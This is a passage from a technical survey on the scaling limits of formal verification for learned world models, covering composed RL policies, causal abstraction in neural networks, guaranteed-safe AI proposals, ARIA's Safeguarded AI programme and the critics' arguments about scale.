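In a second version of the experiment, the agent saw only colour images of its immediate surroundings, each 140 by 140 pixels. The lava option now reached 94%, but the high-level model predicted only 91% for the whole route, and the planner again took the detour. In a third version, the agent rolled a ball with a continuous position and velocity. The researchers also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. By the fourth, the high-level model could predict success without any new training or testing in it.

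However, these contracts were estimates. The researchers ran each option 300 times from randomly chosen entry states, which measures its average reliability, but the theorem requires its reliability from the worst one. If an option always fails from one entry state in 100, its average can still be 99%. But if the previous option always stops in that state, the plan fails every time. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are rough, particularly for the ball, which has infinitely many entry states.

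In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025), Delgrange and colleagues replaced the estimates for their grid world of rooms with learned latent models. They built on the auto-encoded MDPs that Delgrange and colleagues had applied to single control tasks, but trained the policy and its finite model together. The environment had 9 to 49 rooms, each 20 by 20 cells, with adversaries that moved between them. Convolutional networks read each room as a stack of grids marking the walls, adversaries and other items, which resembled an image but didn't come from a camera.

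Every room used the same four policies, one for each exit direction. A standard reinforcement learning agent never learned to reach the goal in the nine-room version, even with extra rewards for getting closer. The table gives the 2024 version's results for the composed policies. The last two columns discount success by 1% per step, so later successes count for less.

| Rooms | Lives | Runs that reached the goal | Discounted success in the latent model | Discounted success measured |
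|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 55% | 0.14 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 3 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 3 | 49% | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 5 | 57% | 0.35 | 0.008 |
| 49 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The paper describes the predictions as close to the measurements, but in four of the five settings they are more than 20 times too high. One reason seems to be that the latent model lets the agent reach the goal far too quickly. In the second row, the measured success rate of 70% and discounted value of 0.010 correspond to successes after about 420 steps, while the predicted value of 0.43 corresponds to at most about 80.

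The formal guarantee does not correct this. The bounds on the transition error range from 0.48 to 0.78 per step, out of a maximum of 1. With these values, the formula used for the single control tasks gives an upper bound of at least 47 on the difference between the latent and real probabilities of success, which is again uninformative.

### Where one option hands over to the next

For the high-level model to be valid, the exit states of one option must be acceptable entry states for the next. Neary and colleagues require every exit set to lie either entirely inside or entirely outside each entry set. For the rolling ball, an exit state is one where the ball is within half a metre of a marked point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. Without the speed limit, the ball could reach the right place too fast for the next option to keep it out of the lava.

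Somebody therefore has to know which variables matter at the boundary. In a world model that takes images as input, the entry and exit sets are regions of latent space, which are hard to write down. The robot also has to detect when it has reached an exit. In the image experiment, Neary and colleagues assumed a mechanism that stops each option at the right moment.

Separate training creates another mismatch, because each policy learns from one distribution of entry states and the planner then produces a different one. Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound for this case, but it multiplies the error by the largest ratio between an entry state's probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. If that ratio is 1.01 and there are 10,000 states, the error is multiplied by about 10⁴³.

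Hazards can also occur between high-level steps. A model that records only which door a robot reaches cannot show whether the robot hit someone on the way, and neither can a world model that predicts only the state 100 steps ahead. The contract therefore has to cover the whole path. Neary and colleagues count touching lava as a failure of the option, and Delgrange and colleagues count meeting an adversary as one. But verifying such a contract means checking every low-level step, so longer time steps save work only in the high-level search.

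The high-level model can also underestimate the chance of success. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues point out that some earlier work treats leaving by the wrong exit as an error. If a robot reaches the intended door 90% of the time and a neighbouring door otherwise, such a contract guarantees only a 90% chance of success, although the robot could often carry on from the other door.

In all these systems, people supplied the hierarchy. Neary and colleagues' agent needed fewer than 2 million training steps in the grid labyrinth, while an agent trained on the whole task needed about 30 million. They call the comparison unfair because only their agent knew the entry and exit states beforehand. Junges and Spaan cite earlier planning work that searches for the hierarchy automatically, but that work aims for a nearly optimal policy, not strict error bounds.

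### The proposal for foundation world models

Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have produced more theory and plans than larger verified systems. *An Algebraic Framework for Hierarchical Probabilistic Abstraction* (2025) describes a conceptual framework for building a probabilistic model in layers that researchers can develop and analyse separately.

Florent Delgrange set out a broader plan in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a paper for the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of the 2026 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. A foundation world model, as he defines it, would persist across tasks, carry a measure of its own reliability and let an agent combine parts that a verifier has already checked. The paper contains no experiments. Its agenda has four parts:

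| Part of the plan | What earlier work provides | What the plan would add |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards derived from formal specifications | Some discounted logics that are efficient to compute and learn | Their use with learned world models |
| Verification during training | Tests that accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model consistent with the data, mainly for small state spaces | Practical algorithms that also plan with a deep world model |
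| Continuous measurement of abstraction error | Conservative bounds, often for a fixed data distribution | Bounds that change with the policy and limit how far ahead the agent plans |
| A language model that writes world models and specifications | Separate work on program-based models and composed policies | A loop in which a verifier's counterexamples lead to repairs |

For the last part, Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model during training when its programs pass verification. He warns that the programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that errors may grow as the abstraction or specification drifts from what it should represent.

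The plan cites the grid-world study as evidence that verified local policies can form a correct overall strategy, but the study's error bounds are far too large. Suppose a plan has 50 options of 100 steps each and must succeed with 99% probability. Even if the policies never fail in the latent model, the transition error could average only about two in a million per step. The best bound in the grid world, 0.48, is about 240,000 times larger than that.

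## Whether trained networks already contain a small high-level model

In the approaches described so far, people impose the abstraction on the network by laying a grid over its states, training an encoder or supplying a list of rooms or objects. But a trained network may already compute with a few meaningful variables. A verifier could then use the values of those variables as its states, and the number of states wouldn't depend on the length of the network's vectors.

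Causal abstraction is the theory of when a small causal model describes a network. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The small model is an abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables always has the same effect as changing the matching activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output.

### Swapping activations in a network that adds

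Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first stores x + y in some group of neurons, L, and then adds z. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite L with the recorded activations.

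If L holds x + y, the last run gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L holds only x, it gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network doesn't use L at all, the answer is still 6. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer. If L held only x, the two would agree only when both inputs had the same y, so the accuracy would be 10%.

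The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs. If the answers agree for every pair, both for L and for the neurons that hold z, this proves that the causal model is an abstraction of the network on these inputs.

Swaps can also expose flaws that ordinary tests miss. Suppose the network gives the answer 99 whenever x is 9 and L holds a sum below 9. No ordinary input triggers this, because x + y is at least 9 when x is 9. The network is right on all 1,000 inputs but fails 45,000 of the million swaps at L, a score of 95.5%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, a small logic network that answers all four inputs correctly but scores only 81.25% on swaps.

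### Finding where a network keeps its variables

The first large test used BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it did with 88% accuracy. They took 1,000 examples that it answered correctly, tried all one million swaps at each candidate location, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap agreed with the causal model. They found sizeable sets for almost every variable, but no variable matched on all the examples.

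One difficulty is that a variable need not have neurons of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a two-neuron network that computes "a and b". The first neuron holds 0.94a − 0.34b, the second holds 0.34a + 0.94b, and the network answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The network is right for all four inputs. But a causal model that matches the first neuron to a and the second to b fails when the first neuron's value from a run where both inputs are true is copied into a run where only b is true. The causal model predicts "true", but the neurons hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false". Rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees recovers a and b as separate coordinates, and the network then matches the causal model on every swap.

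The paper's method, distributed alignment search, finds such rotations by gradient descent without changing the network. Its main test used a network with three layers of 16 neurons that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the first layer, the hypothesis that the network checks each pair separately scored 100% with this method and 60% with a brute-force search over groups of neurons. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, scored about 50%.

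*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two limits, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time. A causal model with one true-or-false variable, for whether the price is above the lower limit, scored 90%, and a model with one variable for each limit scored 86%. Scores can exceed the task accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. Two other causal models, based on the midpoint and on the interval as a whole, scored 70% and 72%. An alignment found with one pair of limits scored 95% on another pair.

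A small high-level model appeals to people who want verifiable states. Alpaca represents each piece of text with 4,096 numbers per layer, and splitting each number's range in two would give about 10¹²³³ cells. The high-level model's two true-or-false variables together have four states, and a specification can refer to them by their meaning. However, those states describe only one narrow task, and the method can find only models that somebody thinks to test.

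Later work has applied the method to larger networks. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) swaps activations in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is ten times the size of Alpaca, to study how it tracks what characters in a story believe. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that a Llama model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### World models and agents

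A dynamics model feeds its state back into itself, so its high-level variables must also determine their own next values. The experiments that come closest to testing this used the world model of two moving objects that Chen and Liu studied. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), an earlier paper on the same model, shows that a single change along four directions of the memory, the fewest that worked, can redirect an object for the next 12 steps.

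Because the change doesn't stay within those directions, the earlier paper calls them an entry point for interventions, not a four-dimensional state. Chen and Liu found the same pattern in a second type of recurrent network, where the entry point had six directions. Both papers leave open whether a larger set of variables would form a closed model. Eight might be enough, since the two objects have eight coordinates between them.

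*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) intervenes on physical concepts inside a pretrained video network. Chen and Liu caution that an immediate change in output doesn't show that a model's dynamics can sustain the altered future. No published alignment appears to cover the full state of a world model or an agent.

### The objection that a flexible map fits any algorithm

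Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and reflections of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild conditions, if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

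Roughly, the map can work like a look-up table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input from them, look up what the algorithm would compute, and return activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer. A network that adds y and z first would then match a causal model that adds x and y first.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, using reversible neural networks. One task was to read a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and name the recipient. The table compares the results of these maps and of rotations on untrained networks, whose weights are random.

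| Network | Trained? | Map | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 16 neurons | Yes | Rotation | 100% |
| Three layers of 16 neurons | No | Flexible | over 80% |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | Yes | Rotation | 90% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | No | Rotation | 69% |
| Pythia, up to 410 million parameters | No | Flexible | 100% |

The 69% for the untrained LLaMA model is little better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The 100% for untrained Pythia models is far more troubling, because a network with random weights can't identify the recipient. Even with flexible maps, the hypothesis about the first object's identity still scored about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was too small.

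The main reply is that an alignment should also work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' map scored low on names not used in training. The alignment in the untrained LLaMA model dropped to 0% in all of Wu and colleagues' robustness checks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm. But they argue that an algorithm explains a network well only if it predicts what the network will do in new circumstances, which is unlikely if the map has little to do with how the network works. As evidence that simple maps can pass this test, they cite *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), which used linear maps. They leave open which maps suit which networks, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way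 to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

The objection is less serious for verification than for explanation. A safety proof needs the small model to include all of the network's behaviour, but the model doesn't have to match how the network actually works. The proof must also cover the map between the network and the small model, and if that map is a look-up table, it contains all the complexity that the small model leaves out. So the map must be simple enough for a verifier to bound, as with the trained encoders of Reed and colleagues.

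### Accurate predictions from an incoherent model

A network can also predict well without containing any coherent small model. Suppose a lift serves 100 floors and moves up or down one floor at a time. A model that always predicts that both moves are possible is right about 198 of the 200 combinations of floor and move, or 99%, but it treats all the floors as a single state.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed tests for this problem in environments that are finite automata. The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which two sequences of moves lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. A coherent model should therefore allow the same onward routes after any two routes to the same street corner, and different ones after routes to different corners.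 The lift model fails the second requirement. Vafa and colleagues tested generative models on games, logic puzzles and navigation. The models did well on existing diagnostics but were much less coherent than they appeared, and could fail on slightly different tasks.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a similar result in physics. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted them accurately, but when the researchers used it to predict forces, the results followed a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data. Newton's laws, used as the high-level model of such a network, could therefore match its predictions on familiar orbits but not elsewhere.

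Interventions can reveal such failures. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) trained image networks on coloured digits. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers changed only a digit's shape or only its colour, the answers disagreed with the shape-based rule half the time because the networks had learned to use colour.

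### What would make a causal abstraction sound

Let f be a dynamics model that turns activations h and an action a into new activations. Let τ be the map that reads the high-level state from the activations, and let F give the high-level states that may come next. The small model is sound over a region R if

τ(f(h, a)) ∈ F(τ(h), a) for every h in R and every action a.

The region must contain all the starting states, and the network must never leave it. If τ returns numbers and F makes a single prediction, it's enough to prove that the two sides differ by at most some ε everywhere in R. The checker can then widen every prediction by ε.

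An interchange score is much weaker evidence. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it relative to a probability distribution over swaps, so it is an average. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the match on the pairs tested but doesn't establish an exact abstraction. If a small model is right 95% of the time at each step and the errors are independent, it stays right for 20 steps only 36% of the time. Even a perfect score on 1,000 random swaps shows only that fewer than 0.3% of swaps fail, with 95% confidence. Testing every swap is rarely possible. With amounts in whole cents, Alpaca's price task has about 250 million inputs and 6 × 10¹⁶ ordered pairs, which would take two million years to test at a thousand swaps a second.

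The score also measures something slightly different from soundness. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, it compares only final outputs and ignores the causal model's variables and rules, whereas a proof about dynamics also needs the next high-level state to match. The score is too strict in another respect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but can become active after a swap. The adding network's faulty answer of 99 comes from such a pathway, so it lowers the score even though no ordinary run can reach it.

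Two recent papers come closer to a guarantee. The coloured-digit study certifies what a network will do under every permitted intervention, provided the right causal model is among 64 candidates. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits (small subsets of a network's components) that provably agree with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs. It can also prove that they agree when the activations outside the circuit vary continuously. The experiments were on vision models, but a proof about a world model would need the same kind of guarantee for its transition network.

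Such a bound doesn't require a grid, but a verifier may still have to split the region to get a tight enough enclosure. Splitting a 512-number memory once along every coordinate gives about 10¹⁵⁴ pieces, so proving that a model is sound could take exponentially many steps even if the model had only four states.

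## How far the record is from the world models that guaranteed-safe AI needs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system come with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world. The guarantee would rest on three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in that model. How badly state explosion affects the proposal depends mainly on how much of the world the model has to include.

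### What the proposal asks of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model detailed enough to express the specification, but not a complete model of the world. It should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of including too much. They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column of the table adds what each grade means for a verifier.

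| Level | World model | What the verifier faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Nothing to check |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A large network as the transition rule |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Many candidate models at once |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Readable rules, possibly with a very large state space |
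| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The same, plus the proof that links them to physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | A proof that assumes nothing about the environment |

DreamerV3 and similar networks are at level 1. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the first plan for the UK funding programme based on these ideas, aimed for levels 2 to 4. A proof about a Dreamer-style network would therefore fall short of that aim even if a verifier could handle the network.

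Learning is still hard to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that people can't write accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal with human users, the economy or ecosystems. One of their suggestions is to have language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4. They expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

For level 4, they name the "immense computational complexity" of producing and verifying the models as a main challenge. They propose composing models, as physicists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They also want to split the safety proof into proofs about components. But many AI components have no formal specification, so a tool would first have to infer the contracts between components.

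One proposal for modelling people is to list a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them. This keeps the model small but can make the results very cautious. If a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second, the model must allow for them being anywhere within 10 metres of where they started after five seconds.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. The specifications in the proofs so far, such as "the car stops before the obstacle", correspond to level 3, handwritten rules for limited properties. Level 7 would encode everything people want in every context. They say that strong guarantees need a verifier of at least level 8, which bounds how much of the state space a finite test has left uncovered. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure and includes formal proofs. Level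 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

They also give a rule for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once an hour for a year takes 8,760 steps, so a 99% guarantee requires ε below about one in 870,000. The best bound that Delgrange and colleagues obtained for a learned finite model of a control task was 0.13. With that as ε, the guarantee would drop below 50% after five steps.

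### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. His plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would let another AI act only when a proof showed that the action met the specification. One part of the programme would build modelling and proof tools, a second would adapt frontier AI models to write world models and proofs, and a third would test the results in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. The second part was also meant to produce, in simulation, a learned controller for a complex and important system with a proved limit on its probability of failure. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine UK teams would work on the third part.

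ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped the selection for the machine-learning part because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that part went to the tools. ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity, according to the programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*. The first-phase projects continue to their planned end. Researchers on one of them have interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

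Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, also drops the goal of an early international consensus on gatekeepers, which had become less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

The stated reasons for these changes are unrelated to state explosion, so the changes aren't evidence that proofs about physical systems failed to scale. But the programme has lost the part that would have most directly tested whether such proofs scale, using a learned controller for a complex system.

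The revised plan is still meant for large systems. Ammann wants a modelling language that doesn't require state spaces to be finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional. She treats verifying such a model as a separate problem from writing it down. She describes physical systems with neural controllers as having "state spaces too large and dynamics too entangled" for older proof techniques, and proposes neural certificates as an alternative.

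### The sizes compared

The table compares the largest verified or model-checked systems with neural world models from 2023 to 2025. Google DeepMind's Genie generates playable scenes from an image. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts the internal vectors of a video network instead of images.

| System | State | Learned part | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verified or checked** | | | |
| Data-transfer protocol | 3.6 billion states | None | Until a deadline |
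| HorizontalCAS collision avoidance | 3 variables, 74.1 million cells | Controller | No limit |
| Quadrotor | 12 variables | Controller with 192 neurons | 50 steps |
| Neural dynamics of Adams and colleagues | 5 variables, 15,000 cells | Dynamics, up to hundreds of neurons per layer | – |
| Robot of Reed and colleagues | 26 variables, 2 of them independent | Encoder and dynamics | No limit |
| Latent tubes of Nath and colleagues (statistical) | 24 variables | World model | 10 steps |
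| LunarLander latent model (uninformative error bound) | 16,384 states | Encoder, dynamics and policy | No limit, discounted |
| Colour emergency braking, 82% decided | 2 variables, 10,000 cells | Image generator with 28,591 parameters, and controller | 238 steps |
| **Neural world models** | | | |
| DreamerV3, default size | 6 × 10⁵⁷ categorical states, plus a real-valued memory | 200 million parameters | 15 imagined steps |
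| Dreamer 4 | Continuous | 2 billion parameters | 9.6 seconds of context |
| V-JEPA 2 | About 360,000 numbers per image | About 1 billion parameters | Depends on the planner |
| Genie (2024) | Discrete image codes | 11 billion parameters | 16 frames |

The number of time steps a proof must cover isn't the main obstacle. The braking proofs cover 238 steps, while DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined runs of 15 steps. Genie 3, from 2025, is an exception because its scenes stay consistent for several minutes at 24 frames a second, which amounts to thousands of frames.

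The gap in network size is much wider. DreamerV3 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as the braking benchmark's image generator, and Genie has nearly 400,000 times as many. Verification also becomes difficult well below a billion parameters. When Akinwande and colleagues tried to verify the braking benchmark with its original colour image generator, which has 3.86 million parameters and uses attention layers, the problem didn't fit in the memory of an H100, a data-centre graphics card.

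The gap in the number of states is even wider, because splitting the range of each of V-JEPA 2's numbers in two would give more than 10¹⁰⁸'⁰⁰⁰ cells. No plausible improvement in hardware or partitioning would make a grid that large usable, so any proof about such a model has to avoid enumerating its states.

### How the gap could close

The most promising way to avoid enumeration is to choose a smaller problem. Dalrymple originally planned to look for applications with well-understood science, measurable state, and behaviour that isn't too sensitive to starting conditions. Each application should also come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to large enough to transform the field, to show how far a method scales.

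A drug pump illustrates how small the model can be. Suppose a patient's body clears half of a drug every hour and a neural network then chooses the next dose, so an amount of x milligrams becomes 0.5x plus the dose. If the pump blocks any dose above 3 milligrams, the condition "at most 6 milligrams" is an invariant, because half of 6 plus 3 is 6. If some patients clear only 40% an hour, the pump must limit doses to 2.4 milligrams to keep the same invariant. The proof uses only the limit on the dose, so it holds for a network of any size.

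But the limit guarantees only that the patient never gets too much. A proof that the patient always gets enough would have to cover the network's choices, unless the pump also had a minimum dose. The clearance rate has to come from patient data, and the proof doesn't hold for anyone whose rate is outside the measured range.

A compact invariant can make it practical to prove that a large system is stable. For example, a power grid with 1,000 generators and two variables per generator would have 10²⁰⁰⁰ cells if each variable were divided into ten intervals. Close to normal operation, however, linear equations describe the generators well, so an engineer can prove stability with a single energy-like function, a weighted sum of squares and products of the variables that falls at every step. Checking this function takes on the order of 2,000³, or 8 billion, multiplications, which a computer can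 do in seconds.

That calculation works only if the equations are linear. A large disturbance takes the generators outside the range where this holds, and a neural controller adds a nonlinear function for every neuron. Ammann uses the same example, a neural network that keeps a power grid stable, and warns that finding a proof in the form of an explicit formula may be intractable. A neural certificate would not need such a formula, but checking it would still involve both the controller and the grid.

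Engineers can also build systems that are easier to verify. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical post by Andrew Dickson (2024), Steve Omohundro points out that the halting problem rules out verifying arbitrary software, but not software designed to be verifiable. Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, wants physical systems designed in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a readable model of a task may be much simpler than a good policy for it, as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong chess program. But simple rules can still leave a very large space to search, since the rules of chess allow more than 10⁴⁰ positions.

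Another option is to check each action just before the system takes it. Dalrymple's plan recommends this especially where checking every case in advance would take exponential computation. The verifier then only has to enclose what could happen from the current state over the next few steps. If it can't prove the action safe in time, a simpler backup controller takes over.

This moves part of the problem to the backup, which has to be safe from every state where it might take over. For the drug pump, the backup can give no dose, at least for a while. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be unsafe. A car therefore needs a proof that it can always stop, and that property is itself an invariant.

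### What AI-written proofs change

AI has made proofs much easier to find. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years, according to Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). That is one or two lines per working day. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose AI models wrote code with a machine-checked proof for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that success rates on a related verification task rose from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems also proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026, some with machine-checked proofs.

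A small program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Tegmark says a checker takes 300 lines of Python.

These proofs also avoid enumeration. In one of Ammann's examples, a team at the organisation that develops Lean used AI to rewrite the compression library zlib and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A one-kilobyte file can have 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, so no test could cover them all. The proof is possible because people designed decompression to reverse compression, and a short argument can follow that design.

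AI provers could search for invariants in the same way, including ones that simpler tools miss. Every action on the three tanks in a row only moves water, so an AI might try "the total is 2 litres". It could also choose a better style of argument. For example, a proof that uses counting can show in a few lines that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon in each, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that proofs using only the basic rule behind many SAT solvers must be exponentially long.

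But even a better prover may fail, because a trained network may have no compact invariant, meaning a short condition that separates its safe states from its unsafe ones. Training rewards accurate predictions, not simple structure. Even with a good invariant, checking one step of the network can require an enormous number of splits. An AI could choose the splits more cleverly, or redesign and retrain the network so that it needs fewer. Redesigning and retraining seems more promising, because it can create structure that the original network lacks.

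Cheaper proofs don't make a model faithful either. Ammann calls it "genuinely hard" to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system.

The successes that Ammann and Tegmark describe are in software, where the code is an exact model of what the program does. Daggitt's theorem-prover proof, the nearest result for a neural controller, relied on a separate tool to verify the network. Extending AI-written proofs to learned dynamics would need a similar division of labour, in which the AI proposes invariants and a specialised verifier bounds the network's outputs.

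### The critics' arguments about scale

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. The sizes in the table support this. He adds that treating the model's rounded computer arithmetic as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant, and that rounding causes real errors in machine learning.

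Omohundro proposes leaving the large network unverified. An untrusted AI would propose an action or design together with a proof, and a trusted system would check only the proof. This approach works for the drug pump, where the dose limit makes the network irrelevant. It doesn't help if the world model is itself a network with billions of parameters, because the proof then has to be about that network. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that a separate world model only moves the difficulty, since someone must still show that the model matches reality.

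Dickson argues that most of the serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model. He says that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple and never interacted. Measuring the body's starting state would also be difficult. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, which implies 1.4 million petabytes for the whole brain.

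These numbers are a strong argument against simulating bodies, but the proposal also includes narrower tasks. One commenter on Dickson's post points to a DNA synthesiser, suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to compare other sequences with it, but no model of the body. The machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version that would limit the risk from any sequence, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that version.

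Another commenter makes the same point about software. It is feasible to prove that a program behaves as its author intended, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a model of that server and of every other system the program might contact. A narrow specification allows a small model, but the proof then doesn't cover most of the possible harms.

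Building models up from physics also has a scale problem. Omohundro argues that physicists already know the laws behind all everyday phenomena and that engineers have formal models for each field. Critics in the same discussion reply that the approximations linking one level to the next vary by application and often rely on measurements. Even a commenter who agrees with Omohundro on the physics estimates that direct calculations from the theory of quarks can handle about two nuclear particles, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. In practice, a verifier would start from engineering models and their measured errors, which would fall short of level 4.

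A newer objection comes from complexity theory. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young announces a proof that even simplified forms of the problem of an AI system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. If, as most computer scientists believe, NP-complete problems have no efficient general solution, then no method can check every such system quickly. This limit concerns the hardest cases. SAT is also NP-complete, yet hardware engineers routinely use SAT solvers on large circuits. Omohundro's argument about design also applies here, because engineers can choose systems that are easy to check. It is still unclear whether those systems are capable enough to compete with the others.

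Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both point to the lack of working examples. Dickson argues that proofs about physical machines such as drones would be so valuable that, if they were practical, some would already exist. Omohundro replies that the work has been too laborious for most purposes and that AI is about to make it easy. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a proponent, describes Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's critiques as the two most substantive. In a comment on that response, Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration project. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether it will fund another round of applications before then.
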